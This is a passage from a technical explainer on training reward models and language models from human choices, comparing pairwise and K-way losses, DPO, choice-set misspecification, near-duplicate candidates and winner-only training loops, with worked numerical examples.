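where y_w is the higher-ranked response in a pair, y_l is the lower-ranked one and σ is the logistic function. All the pairs now contribute to one update. Dividing by the number of pairs also stops a ranking of nine from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. As a further benefit, the reward model has to process each response only once, and the training program can reuse the score in every pair. Accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably.

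InstructGPT's training started with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The reward model then learned from rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and PPO trained the policy on 31,000 more that needed no human labels. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. These results don't isolate the effect of ranking, since the demonstrations also helped.

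The reward models generalised to raters they had not been trained on. When the researchers held back one group of raters at a time, the models predicted that group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters included in training.

### One loss for the whole set, or one for each pair

Splitting a ranking into pairs is convenient, but it treats the pairs as independent. They aren't, because if A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. The *Plackett-Luce model* instead computes the probability of the whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of picks in which the rater chooses the best of all K candidates, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each pick follows the Luce rule.

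The four summaries from the first section have rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. With β = 1, the chance that a rater ranks them A, B, C, D is about 18%. This is the product of the chances of picking A from all four (57.9%), B from the remaining three (50.6%) and C from the last two (62.2%). Multiplying the probabilities for the six pairs instead gives about 15%.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two approaches mathematically. Both find the correct rewards if there are enough rankings. With large amounts of data, however, the K-way loss gives estimates with lower variance, so it needs fewer rankings for the same precision. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, the K-way loss had the smaller error with both four and nine candidates, and its advantage was greater with nine.

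The proof assumes that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. In practice, training usually changes a reward model's features too, and the Luce rule is inaccurate when candidates are near-copies of each other. The theorem also concerns complete rankings. For single picks, the same general principle favours the K-way loss, again only if the Luce rule describes the raters correctly.

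A better estimate of the rewards doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible outputs in which a policy that always chooses the highest estimated reward does badly on average, however many comparisons it learns from. It does badly because the estimated rewards of outputs that rarely appear in the data can be far too high. A policy that penalizes such outputs does well in the same case. They see this as a theoretical reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the kinds of text that raters have judged.

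### What happens to the unchosen texts

Rankings also addressed an objection to single picks. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) states that selecting only the best output "disregards the unselected samples" and may give an incomplete picture of what people want. Whether this is true depends on the loss function used in training.

The loss that Ziegler and colleagues used includes the unchosen texts in the denominator, so it can fall only if the chosen text's reward rises relative to theirs. Its gradient raises the chosen text's reward in proportion to 1 − P, where P is that text's predicted probability, and lowers every other text's reward in proportion to its own P. Suppose the rater picks B from the four summaries. The last column shows the effect of instead splitting that pick into three pairs, B over A, B over C and B over D, and adding up their losses.

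| Summary | Predicted chance of a pick | Push from the K-way loss | Push from three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.9% | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| B (picked) | 21.3% | +0.79 | +1.38 |
| C | 12.9% | −0.13 | −0.38 |
| D | 7.8% | −0.08 | −0.27 |

The K-way loss puts 74% of its downward push on A, the summary that the reward model had wrongly scored highest, compared with 53% for the three pairs. The pairs put a larger share on C and D, which the model already scored below B. In both cases, the unchosen summaries affect what the model learns.

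The objection is correct for winner-only training, where the loss is −log π(y_b | x). This loss would be the same if the rater had picked B over entirely different summaries. The language model's own softmax normalizes over all possible next tokens, not over the other candidates. Raising the probability of B therefore takes probability away from other texts in general, without singling out the ones the rater rejected.

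The objection is also partly correct for the K-way loss, because a pick doesn't record how the rater would order the unchosen texts. In the table, A falls more than D only because the model had scored it higher. The rater may have considered A a close second or the worst of the four. A pick from four candidates can convey at most 2 bits, compared with 4.6 bits for a full ranking. With nine candidates, the limits are 3.2 and 18.5 bits. A rater who orders the weaker candidates almost at random conveys much less than the limit for a full ranking.

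### Direct preference optimisation

By 2022, the standard recipe required a reward model and a reinforcement learning stage that sampled new texts throughout training. DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, needs neither. It is based on the first section's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π* = π₀ exp(r/λ)/Z.

Reinforcement learning maximises the average of r − λ log(π/π₀) over the policy's own outputs. Dividing by −λ turns this into minimising the average of

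log(π/π₀) − r/λ

The definition of π* gives log π₀ + r/λ = log π* + log Z, so the expression equals

log(π/π*) − log Z

The average of the first term is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. Since Z doesn't depend on π, the best choice is π = π*.

Solving the formula for the reward led to the pairwise loss in the first section, because Z drops out of the choice rule. It drops out for any number of candidates. Write s(y) = λ log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) for the reward that a policy implies, without the constant λ log Z. For a pick b from K candidates, the loss is

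−log( exp(s(y_b)) / Σⱼ exp(s(yⱼ)) )

With two candidates, this becomes −log σ(s(y_b) − s(y_other)), the usual DPO loss. For a complete ranking, Rafailov and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which adds up one such term for each successive pick. Before training, the policy equals π₀, so every s is zero and, with four candidates, each has a predicted 25% chance of being chosen. The first update therefore pushes the chosen text up with a weight of 0.75λ and each of the others down with a weight of 0.25λ.

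Replacing the reward with a ratio of probabilities doesn't rule out any rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can take this form, apart from a constant for each prompt, as long as π₀ gives every possible output some probability.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, it preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, at the best setting for each. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's preferred DPO's 58% of the time. Training only on the chosen summaries hardly improved on the starting model. When the same models summarised news articles, which were not in their training data, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO 26%.

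These tests show that DPO can match a fairly small PPO system with much less computation, but not which method works better for large models. DPO also normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it lacks the fresh human choices that seemed to help Ziegler and colleagues with summaries. If another model wrote the texts in that set, its probabilities may not be available to use as π₀. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute for π₀ to imitate the chosen texts.

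### DPO with more than two candidates

Most later work used pairwise DPO, even when more than two candidates were available. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) tested what is lost by training only on pairs. They sampled several responses to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and had a reward model choose among them. They then trained the model in different ways and measured how often an AI judge preferred each version's answers to those of a GPT-4 model on two sets of test questions.

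| Training data and loss | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Best of the set, K-way loss | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| All pairs implied by a top-two ranking, DPO | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |

The K-way loss did better than splitting the data into pairs, which fits the theory of Zhu and colleagues, although the training data for the last row carried more information because it also included the second-best response. The advantage over ordinary DPO is less certain because it almost disappears after adjusting for length, so part of the gain probably came from longer answers that the judge preferred. A reward model made the choices, so the experiment doesn't show how the losses compare on human choices, which are less consistent.

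Tang and Feng also replaced the Luce rule with one that uses only the order of the candidates. Each step down the ranking multiplies the chance of a pick by a fixed number φ between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5 and four candidates, the chances are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%, however far apart the rewards are. This rule allows for careless mistakes even when one candidate is obviously best, whereas the plain Luce rule practically excludes them. For picks of the best response, this version scored 51.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.3% on Arena-Hard, but its length-adjusted score was slightly lower, at 39.2%.

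### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The four-way picks of 2019 and the rankings of 2022 have mostly fallen out of use. According to Lambert, the most common way to collect preferences is to show two responses and ask which is better, and by how much. Public research also tends to use pairs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), for example, uses only pairs for training. Nvidia's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent collections of human preferences released by a developer. Its 2025 edition covers general chat, science, code and several languages.

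Companies reveal much less about the human choices behind their main models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how they balance human preferences against those of AI judges. Many new teams skip human data because even a small contract with a data company can cost about $500,000.

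Developers still apply two lessons from 2019. They want preferences about texts from the model in training, or at least from a closely related one, and they collect these preferences in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. Meta collected preferences for Llama 2, its 2023 model, in 14 stages.

Larger candidate sets survive in a different form. A developer samples N responses, has a person or an AI judge identify the best, and pairs it with one of the others for training. The remaining N − 2 responses never reach the loss, so here the objection about discarded samples applies. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In the simplest version, the rejected response is an independent sample from the same policy.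 If no single response is very common, the learned reward is approximately

r(y) = (N − 1) log F(y) + constant

where F(y) is the share of the policy's responses that are no better than y. The reward model puts the responses in the right order, but the size of the gaps depends on N. Between a median response and one better than 90% of the rest, the gap is 0.59 for N = 2 and 1.76 for N = 4. Wider gaps are easier to learn from a limited number of labels.

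But a larger N also narrows the range of comparisons. The best of two responses is below the median 25% of the time, the best of four only 6%, and the best of 16 almost never. The data then contain few comparisons between mediocre responses, so the reward model has little basis for ranking them. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the main expense. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats scarce labels as the usual case because human judgments cost far more than extra responses. But the recommendation for a large N depends on the picker always finding the best response, which becomes harder for a person as the set grows.

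## What the unchosen candidates reveal, 2020 to 2026

When a rater picks one summary out of four, the meaning of the pick depends on the three they rejected. In 2020 Jeon and colleagues built a general theory of human feedback on this idea, called *reward-rational choice*. It treats every piece of feedback, from a click to a push on a robot's arm, as a choice that approximately maximises the person's reward. To interpret a choice, a trainer has to specify the *choice set* C, which contains everything the person could have chosen, and the *grounding function* ψ, which turns each option into a rollout because the reward function only scores rollouts.

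Bayes' rule then updates the trainer's beliefs about the reward function r after the person chooses c:

P(r | c) ∝ P(r) × exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

P(r) is the belief before the choice, and the fraction is the Luce rule, summed over every option c′ in the choice set.

When a rater picks among rollouts on a screen, each option is already a rollout, so ψ, which maps options to rollouts, changes nothing. Other kinds of feedback have to be converted. A person who switches a robot off has chosen between pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing it corresponds to a rollout in which the robot moves normally up to that moment and then stands still. Doing nothing corresponds to the rollout the robot was about to complete. The button press is therefore a comparison between two rollouts, although nobody showed the person the second one.

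### The same pick from different sets

Suppose a delivery robot has three possible rollouts, each scored for speed and safety. F is fast and scores (2, 0), M is a compromise at (1, 1), and S is safe at (0, 2). The trainer knows that the rater values only speed or only safety, considers the two equally likely, and assumes β = 1. The rater picks M.

| Candidate set | Chance of picking M if only speed matters | Chance of picking M if only safety matters | Belief in safety after the pick |
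|---|---|---|---|
| M and F | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| M and S | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| F, M and S | 24% | 24% | 50% |

In the first row, a rater who values only safety gives M a reward of 1 and F a reward of 0, so the chance that they pick M is e/(e + 1), or 73%. A rater who values only speed gives M a reward of 1 and F a reward of 2, so their chance of picking M is 27%. If both kinds of rater are equally likely at the start, seeing M picked over F raises the probability that the rater values only safety from 50% to 73%. A second, independent pick of M over F would raise it to 88%.

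The trainer should conclude that the rater probably values safety in the first row and speed in the second. Training only on winners can't capture this difference, because the winner is the same in all three rows.

The choice of M from all three rollouts doesn't show whether the rater favors speed or safety, but it casts doubt on the trainer's assumptions, because neither kind of rater was likely to pick M. The trainer could also allow for a third kind, who gives speed and safety equal weight. This balanced rater finds all three rollouts equally good and picks M 33% of the time. If the trainer initially considers the three kinds equally likely, the choice of M raises the probability that the rater is balanced from 33% to 41%.

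The example also shows a risk in storing a pick from a larger set as a single pair, as many developers do. If the rater picked M from all three, a record of "M over F" suggests a preference for safety, while "M over S" suggests a preference for speed. If the developer draws the rejected rollout at random and raters follow the Luce rule, these errors cancel out over many picks. They may not if the developer always uses the weakest candidate instead.

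### Sets that the trainer must guess

When a person picks among candidates on a screen, the set of options is explicit, whereas the set behind a demonstration is implicit. Jeon and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. An implicit set may be guessed wrongly, but it can be enormous because the person searches it without being shown the options.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much an implicit set of alternatives can add. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people make no mistakes, so each choice rules out some of the possible weights. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most. A demonstration implies that each action was at least as good as every other action available at that moment, whereas a comparison gives only one inequality.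 With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops, because they can eventually rank all possible rollouts.

Even unlimited feedback from one environment left some weights undetermined. If every path in a building avoids the stairs, for example, no choice among those paths can show how a person feels about stairs. The same is true of any candidate set, so a rater can't express a preference about tone if all four summaries have the same tone.

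The guess about which alternatives a person implicitly rejected also matters in practice. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback in simulated robotics and driving tasks. They paired each demonstration with a rollout that the person had supposedly rejected. Rollouts from a policy that acted at random worked better than other imperfect rollouts. Programs generated all the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show which alternatives real people have in mind when they demonstrate a task.

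### How much information a pick carries

A pick from K candidates has K possible outcomes, so it conveys at most log₂ K bits, which is 2 bits for four candidates. A full ranking has K! possible outcomes, so it conveys at most log₂(K!) bits, or about 4.6 bits for four candidates. The K − 1 comparisons that a pick implies are not independent evidence. The three implied by one pick among four convey at most 2 bits in total, whereas three separate comparisons could convey 3.

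A pick reaches its limit only if every candidate was equally likely to win beforehand and the rater never chooses at random. In the delivery example, the question of whether the rater values speed or safety is worth exactly 1 bit. The expected information about that question is far below the limit for each set:

| Candidate set | Limit for one pick | Expected information about the rater |
|---|---|---|
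| M and F | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
| F and S | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| F, M and S | 1.58 bits | 0.36 bits |

Adding M to the pair F and S raises the maximum information a choice can provide but lowers the expected information. The rater picks M about a quarter of the time, and that pick doesn't help distinguish a preference for speed from a preference for safety. A larger set is therefore not always more informative, and it takes the rater longer to read.

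The pseudonymous writer janus uses the same unit to report how much human selection went into a language model's text. Picking one of four continuations counts as 2 bits. A table of "bot credits" in *Simulators*, an outline and draft essay written with GPT-3, lists 1,455 tokens and 196.82 bits of selection, or 0.14 bits per token, equivalent to about 98 picks from sets of four. This helps readers judge how much of the text's quality might be due to the person. However, counting only the picks that led to the final version would leave out picks on any branches the person later abandoned.

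### When the trainer assumes the wrong set

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the trainer guesses wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a store sells two packs of peanuts, but a shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

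The researchers sorted such errors by whether the best option was really available to the person and by how the assumed set of options differs from the real one. They excluded cases where the person chooses something outside the assumed set, because the error is then obvious.

They tested each class in four simulated worlds, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares with a goal in one corner and lava in some places. The reward was a weighted sum of three features: contact with lava, reaching the goal and the number of steps. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from their real set. The learning algorithm then inferred the reward twice, once with the real set and once with the wrong one, and computed the best policy for each inferred reward. *Regret* is the true reward lost by using the wrong set, so negative regret means the error helped.

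| Class | Where the best option is | Assumed set compared with the real set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In both sets | Smaller | 0.04 |
| A2 | In both sets | Larger | −0.04 |
| A3 | In both sets | Partly different | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only in the assumed set | Larger | 0.23 |
| B3 | Only in the assumed set | Partly different | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong set often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose a person would choose the same option from set X as from set Y. If the regret is 0.3 when the real set is X and the trainer assumes Y, then it is −0.3 when the real set is Y and the trainer assumes X, because the two inferences are swapped. When both mistakes are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

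B3 was much worse, with a maximum regret of 24.7. In one case, the person could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The assumed set contained that path but not the worse one that the person rejected. All the other paths in the set were shorter and touched less lava, so the algorithm inferred that the person wanted long paths and lava, the opposite of the truth. This complete reversal can't happen in B2, because the assumed set there also includes the options that the person rejected.

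Freedman and colleagues suggest that trainers should, when in doubt, assume a large choice set, which makes B3 less likely. The evidence is limited because each class had only 24 trials, the sets were mostly random, and all the feedback was demonstrations. Assuming a larger set can also cause a B2 error. In a fifth world, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so overlooked one that avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere. The algorithm treated that path as one the person had rejected, and the regret was 0.67.

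### A rater who stops reading

A trainer knows which candidates were on the screen but may not know the rater's actual choice set. A rater who reads only the first two candidates is choosing between those two, however many were shown.

Suppose the delivery robot's rater sees F and M first, followed by two different rollouts that both score (0, 2). The rater values safety, reads only F and M, and picks M. After this pick, the correct probability that the rater values safety is 73%. A trainer who assumes the rater read all four rollouts arrives at 40%, because a rater who valued safety would probably have picked one of the last two. In this B2 error, the trainer thinks the rater more likely cares only about speed, even though the rater picked the safer of the two rollouts they read.

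Skipping candidates can also make the trainer too confident in a correct belief. Suppose a rater who values speed picks F over M and never reads S. The trainer should be 73% confident that the rater values speed, but a trainer who assumes the rater read all three will be 88% confident. This A2 error raises confidence because S was a poor candidate and the trainer counts the pick as a rejection of it. In the gridworlds, A2 errors more often left the algorithm less certain than it should have been, so the direction of the error depends on the options.

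The neutrality theorem doesn't apply when raters skip candidates. It requires errors in both directions to be equally likely, but skipping always makes the real set of candidates smaller than the assumed one.

Shuffling the candidates reduces the error that arises when raters don't read all of them. Suppose that a rater always prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, but reads only the first two of the four. In random order, A wins 50% of the time, B 33%, C 17% and D never. A reward model trained on these picks ranks the candidates correctly, but scores A only ln 1.5, or 0.41, above B. Under the Luce rule, that gap implies that the rater would pick A over B only 60% of the time, although they would do so every time they read both. Without shuffling, if a policy or interface consistently put the best candidate last, the reward model would learn to rank that candidate as the worst.

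### Near-duplicates in the candidate set

Even a rater who reads everything can mislead the Luce rule if two candidates are almost the same. Suppose that half of all raters prefer summary A and half prefer B. A set contains A, B and a near-copy of B. The raters who prefer A all pick it, while the others divide their picks between B and the copy. A therefore gets 50% of the picks, and B and its copy get 25% each. The Luce rule can reproduce these percentages only if

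r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.50 / 0.25) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

From this gap, the rule predicts that A would beat B in two thirds of direct comparisons, but the true figure is half. The prediction is wrong because the rule assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which means that a third candidate never changes the odds between the other two.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed that the error can be large enough to favour the less popular kind of output. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of message and 40% prefer another, and each set has two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. Each popular message gets 30% of the picks, and the less popular one gets 40%. The less popular message's inferred reward is therefore higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29, and training pushes the policy towards it.

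More generally, they prove that the error occurs when the popular kind's average share of the candidates, in sets that contain both kinds, is larger than the share of people who prefer it. In a mixed set of two, each kind is always half of the candidates, so the reward model still scores the popular kind higher. In larger sets, a starting policy that already writes mostly what people prefer can cause the error. If it writes the popular kind 80% of the time, that kind's average share in mixed sets of four is 66%. This is more than the 60% of people who prefer it, so the reward model scores the less popular kind higher.

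In simulations with these numbers and sets of more than two candidates, the trained policies ended up writing almost only unpopular messages. This is more extreme than a normal training run would produce, because the KL penalty became weaker relative to the reward as the data grew. With a fixed penalty weight of λ = 0.5, a false gap of 0.29 would multiply the odds of an unpopular message by about 1.8.

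Xu and colleagues also tested real text by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether the physicist Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions that favoured informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether the set had two answers or four. The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs and another on 800 sets, each with three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5.

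The model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. The model trained on sets of four was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. This is because each of the three GPT-4 answers got about 23% of the picks and the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%, which under the Luce rule wrongly implies that the GPT-3.5 answer's score is about 0.25 higher. The researchers made the sets lopsided on purpose and used only one question, a factual one to which a model's answers are bound to be similar. The experiment shows that the error can reverse a reward model's ranking, but not how often this happens with ordinary candidates.

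Some training methods have a related problem even with pairs, because their reward is the policy's log-probability alone, whereas DPO first divides the policy's probability by the starting policy's. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea to another, and there are ten ways to phrase the preferred idea and 100 ways to phrase the other. A policy that matches these preferences gives each phrasing of the preferred idea 1.5 times the probability of each phrasing of the other, so it expresses the preferred idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because a long answer has more equivalent phrasings.

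### Splitting picks into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each pick into several pairwise choices might be more robust, though they warn that it could have other flaws. It doesn't help with exact copies. In the earlier set of A, B and the copy of B, A beats B in the 50% of cases where the rater picks A, and B beats A in the 25% where the rater picks B. When the rater picks the copy, the data contain no comparison between A and B. A therefore wins two thirds of the recorded comparisons with B, which gives the same false gap of ln 2.

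Raters provide the missing comparison if they rank all the candidates or judge A and B separately. The table is based on the assumption that raters order B and its copy at random.

| Data from the same raters | Inferred reward of A minus that of B (correct value: 0) |
|---|---|
| Picks from all three, K-way loss | 0.69 |
| Picks from all three, split into pairs | 0.69 |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce model | −0.25 |
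| Full rankings, split into pairs | 0 |
| Separate comparisons of A and B | 0 |

The Plackett-Luce model errs in the opposite direction. A comes last in half of the rankings, behind both B and the copy, and the model counts this as two separate defeats. Zhu and colleagues' proof in favour of the K-way loss therefore doesn't cover such sets.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-duplicates can also distort the standard way of fitting rewards to pairwise comparisons when raters disagree. If every pair of candidates appears equally often, the fitted rewards rank the candidates by their average win rate against all the others, so an opponent with several copies counts several times in that average.

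For example, suppose B beats A in 65% of comparisons and beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 80%. The table gives the average win rates before and after someone adds a copy of C.

| Candidate | Average win rate with A, B and C | Average win rate with a copy of C added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 65.0% |
| B | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| C | 30.0% | 36.7% |

Adding the copy of C moves A ahead of B, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. A benefits because raters prefer it to C especially often, and those wins now count twice. The order can change because the raters have different tastes and the reward model fits one set of rewards to all of them. It couldn't change if a single set of rewards explained all the comparisons.

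### Remedies for near-duplicates

The simplest way to correct picks for copies is to treat each group of copies as one candidate. In the Luce rule, we divide each candidate's exponential by the number of copies in its group. B and its copy then each count for half, so if people pick A 50% of the time and B and its copy 25% each, A and B have equal rewards. Real candidates are rarely exact copies, so a practical version needs a measure of similarity.

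Procaccia and colleagues propose such a version for pairwise data. They represent each candidate as a point in a space of features and give it a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other candidate. They then multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both candidates. For example, three candidates at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025, so their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. In the example with A, B and C, the copies of C would share one weight and B would stay in first place.

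The researchers proved that this method is robust to near-duplicates, and tested it on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the standard loss, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-copies to the data put those focused on art first. With the weighted loss, adding near-copies hardly changed the average rewards.

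This was a single prompt with simulated raters, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common harmful duplicates are. Their proof also requires many comparisons of every pair, but a developer often generates a new response for each comparison and never reuses it. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and comparing the groups. Either approach depends on a measure of similarity that matches people's judgment. Software may score two summaries that differ only in a date as almost identical, but a rater who knows the right date will strongly prefer one.

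Weights don't remove the disagreement among raters. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover a population's average reward from pairwise choices, even with two people and unlimited data. If one person prefers A to B by a reward gap of 10 and another prefers B by a gap of 1, A wins about 63% of the comparisons when β = 1. If the first person's gap were 100, A would still win about 63%, although the average gap would be 11 times as large.

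Disagreement can also produce cycles, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Giving each response a single score can't represent a cycle. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead give each response a list of numbers and compute a preference from the lists of both responses. In the simplest case, each response is an arrow on a flat surface, and the preference depends on the angle from one arrow to the other, so three arrows 120 degrees apart form a cycle. Their model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry model, which uses single scores, did no better than guessing. However, their model doesn't reduce the weight of near-duplicates in its training data.

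## Training only on the winners, 2022 to 2026

The remedies for near-duplicates all need a record of the candidates that the rater rejected. Many collections of human choices contain only the outputs that somebody liked, which is enough for winner-only training. Since 2024, several groups have worked out mathematically what this method does to a model over many rounds.

### Top-rated texts and enlarged images

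OpenAI used the method, under the name FeedME, for several language models available in 2022, including text-davinci-002. Labellers rated samples from its models for overall quality, and OpenAI trained a model to imitate those rated 7 out of 7, along with human-written demonstrations. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, the next model, text-davinci-003, instead used PPO and a reward model trained on graders' comparisons. Before OpenAI described how it had trained text-davinci-002, some researchers had blamed reinforcement learning for the lack of variety in the model's answers. Imitating either the top-rated samples or the demonstrations could also have reduced the variety.

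FeedME relied on ratings, whereas users of the image generator Midjourney choose between pictures. According to *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images* (2024), Midjourney generates four pictures for each prompt, and users can enlarge the ones they prefer. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *JourneyDB*, collected 4,692,751 images with their prompts from Midjourney's public channel on the chat platform Discord. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point out that this dataset includes only enlarged images. It therefore leaves out the pictures users passed over.

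The images come from about 1.73 million distinct prompts, an average of 2.7 images per prompt, presumably because some users enlarged several pictures and some prompts ran more than once. Sun and colleagues built JourneyDB for models that interpret generated images, for example by guessing the prompt. Lambert reports that Midjourney itself trains on users' choices, but the existence of JourneyDB doesn't show that anyone has trained an image generator on it.

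A developer who keeps only samples rated 7 out of 7 may keep all four for a prompt or none, while a forced choice keeps exactly one, even if all four are poor. Midjourney users can leave without enlarging an image, so the prompts that the model handles worst may be missing from the data.

### How picks change a model's probabilities

Ferbach and colleagues studied a loop in which a model produces K candidates, a person picks one by the Luce rule, and the next model trains only on those picks. That model then produces the candidates for the following round.

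Write p_t(x) for the probability that the model in round t produces output x. The output can appear in any of the K positions in the candidate set, with probability p_t(x) in each. Its average chance of winning is the same in every position. A model that learns to reproduce the picks exactly will therefore have the probabilities

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) H(x), where H(x) = K × average of exp(r(x)) / ( exp(r(x)) + Σ exp(r(xᵢ)) )

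The sum runs over the other K − 1 candidates, and the average is over the candidates the model might produce. The fraction is a chance of winning, so it lies between 0 and 1, and H(x) lies between 0 and K. If the model produces an outstanding image once in a thousand samples, a round with K = 4 can make it at most four times as common.

For example, suppose half of a model's outputs are good, with exp(r) = 3, and the other half are mediocre, with exp(r) = 1. Two candidates are both good 25% of the time, in which case the pick is certain to be good. One is good and the other mediocre 50% of the time, and the good one then wins three times out of four. The next model's share of good outputs is therefore 25% + (50% × 3/4) = 62.5%. The table extends this calculation to more candidates and rounds.

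| Candidates per pick | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 69.4% | 84.3% | 92.9% |
| Limit of very many | 75.0% | 90.0% | 96.4% |

The bottom row follows from a simpler formula. In a very large candidate set, the average of exp(r) over the candidates is almost the same every time, so H(x) becomes exp(r(x)) divided by that average. Each round then multiplies every probability by exp(r(x)) and rescales the total to one. After t rounds,

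p_t(x) = p₀(x) exp( t r(x) ) / Z_t

This is the first section's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with a penalty weight of λ = 1/t. Two rounds correspond to λ = 0.5 and ten rounds to λ = 0.1. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising, because the training only imitates the chosen outputs and never computes a reward. The risk is that every extra round weakens the implied penalty, whereas a developer who uses an actual KL penalty decides in advance how far the policy may move.

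Ratings lead to a similar formula. If a(x) is the chance that raters give output x the top mark, training on top-rated samples multiplies the probability of x by a(x) divided by the average of a. If half the outputs are good and they get 7 out of 7 three times as often as the mediocre ones, one round raises their share to 75%, the same as training on picks from a very large set. This formula applies to samples from one prompt; across prompts, a fixed rating threshold also gives more weight to the prompts that the model already handles well.

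The result partly answers the objection that training only on winners ignores the losers. The training loss for a single pick does ignore them, but mediocre outputs lose more often, so they are rarer among the picks than among the candidates. A model can learn this from the frequencies if it has enough picks and produced the candidates itself. An image generator other than Midjourney, trained on JourneyDB, would instead learn to imitate Midjourney's pictures, with a bias towards the ones Midjourney's users enlarged.

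### Why reward rises and variety disappears

In the limit of many candidates, the average of exp(r) after a round is the old average of exp(2r) divided by the old average of exp(r). Since the average of a square equals the squared average plus the variance, this is

new average = old average + variance of exp(r) / old average

In the example, the average starts at 2 and the variance at 1, so the first round raises the average by 0.5. The variance is then 0.75, and the second round adds another 0.3. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with a limited number of candidates, K, the gain is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance, divided by the highest possible value of exp(r).

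Training on the picks therefore raises the average reward only while the outputs differ in reward. The average can't rise above the maximum, so the variance must shrink to zero. Eventually only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to each other. If two equally good styles made up 30% and 10% of the first model's outputs, and everything else was worse, they end up at 75% and 25%.

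Exact ties are probably rare, and a small advantage grows with each round. With many candidates, an extra reward of 0.5 multiplies one output's odds against another by 1.65 per round, or by about 148 after ten rounds. An extra reward of 0.01 would take 500 rounds to have the same effect, so differences this small matter little unless a developer retrains many times.

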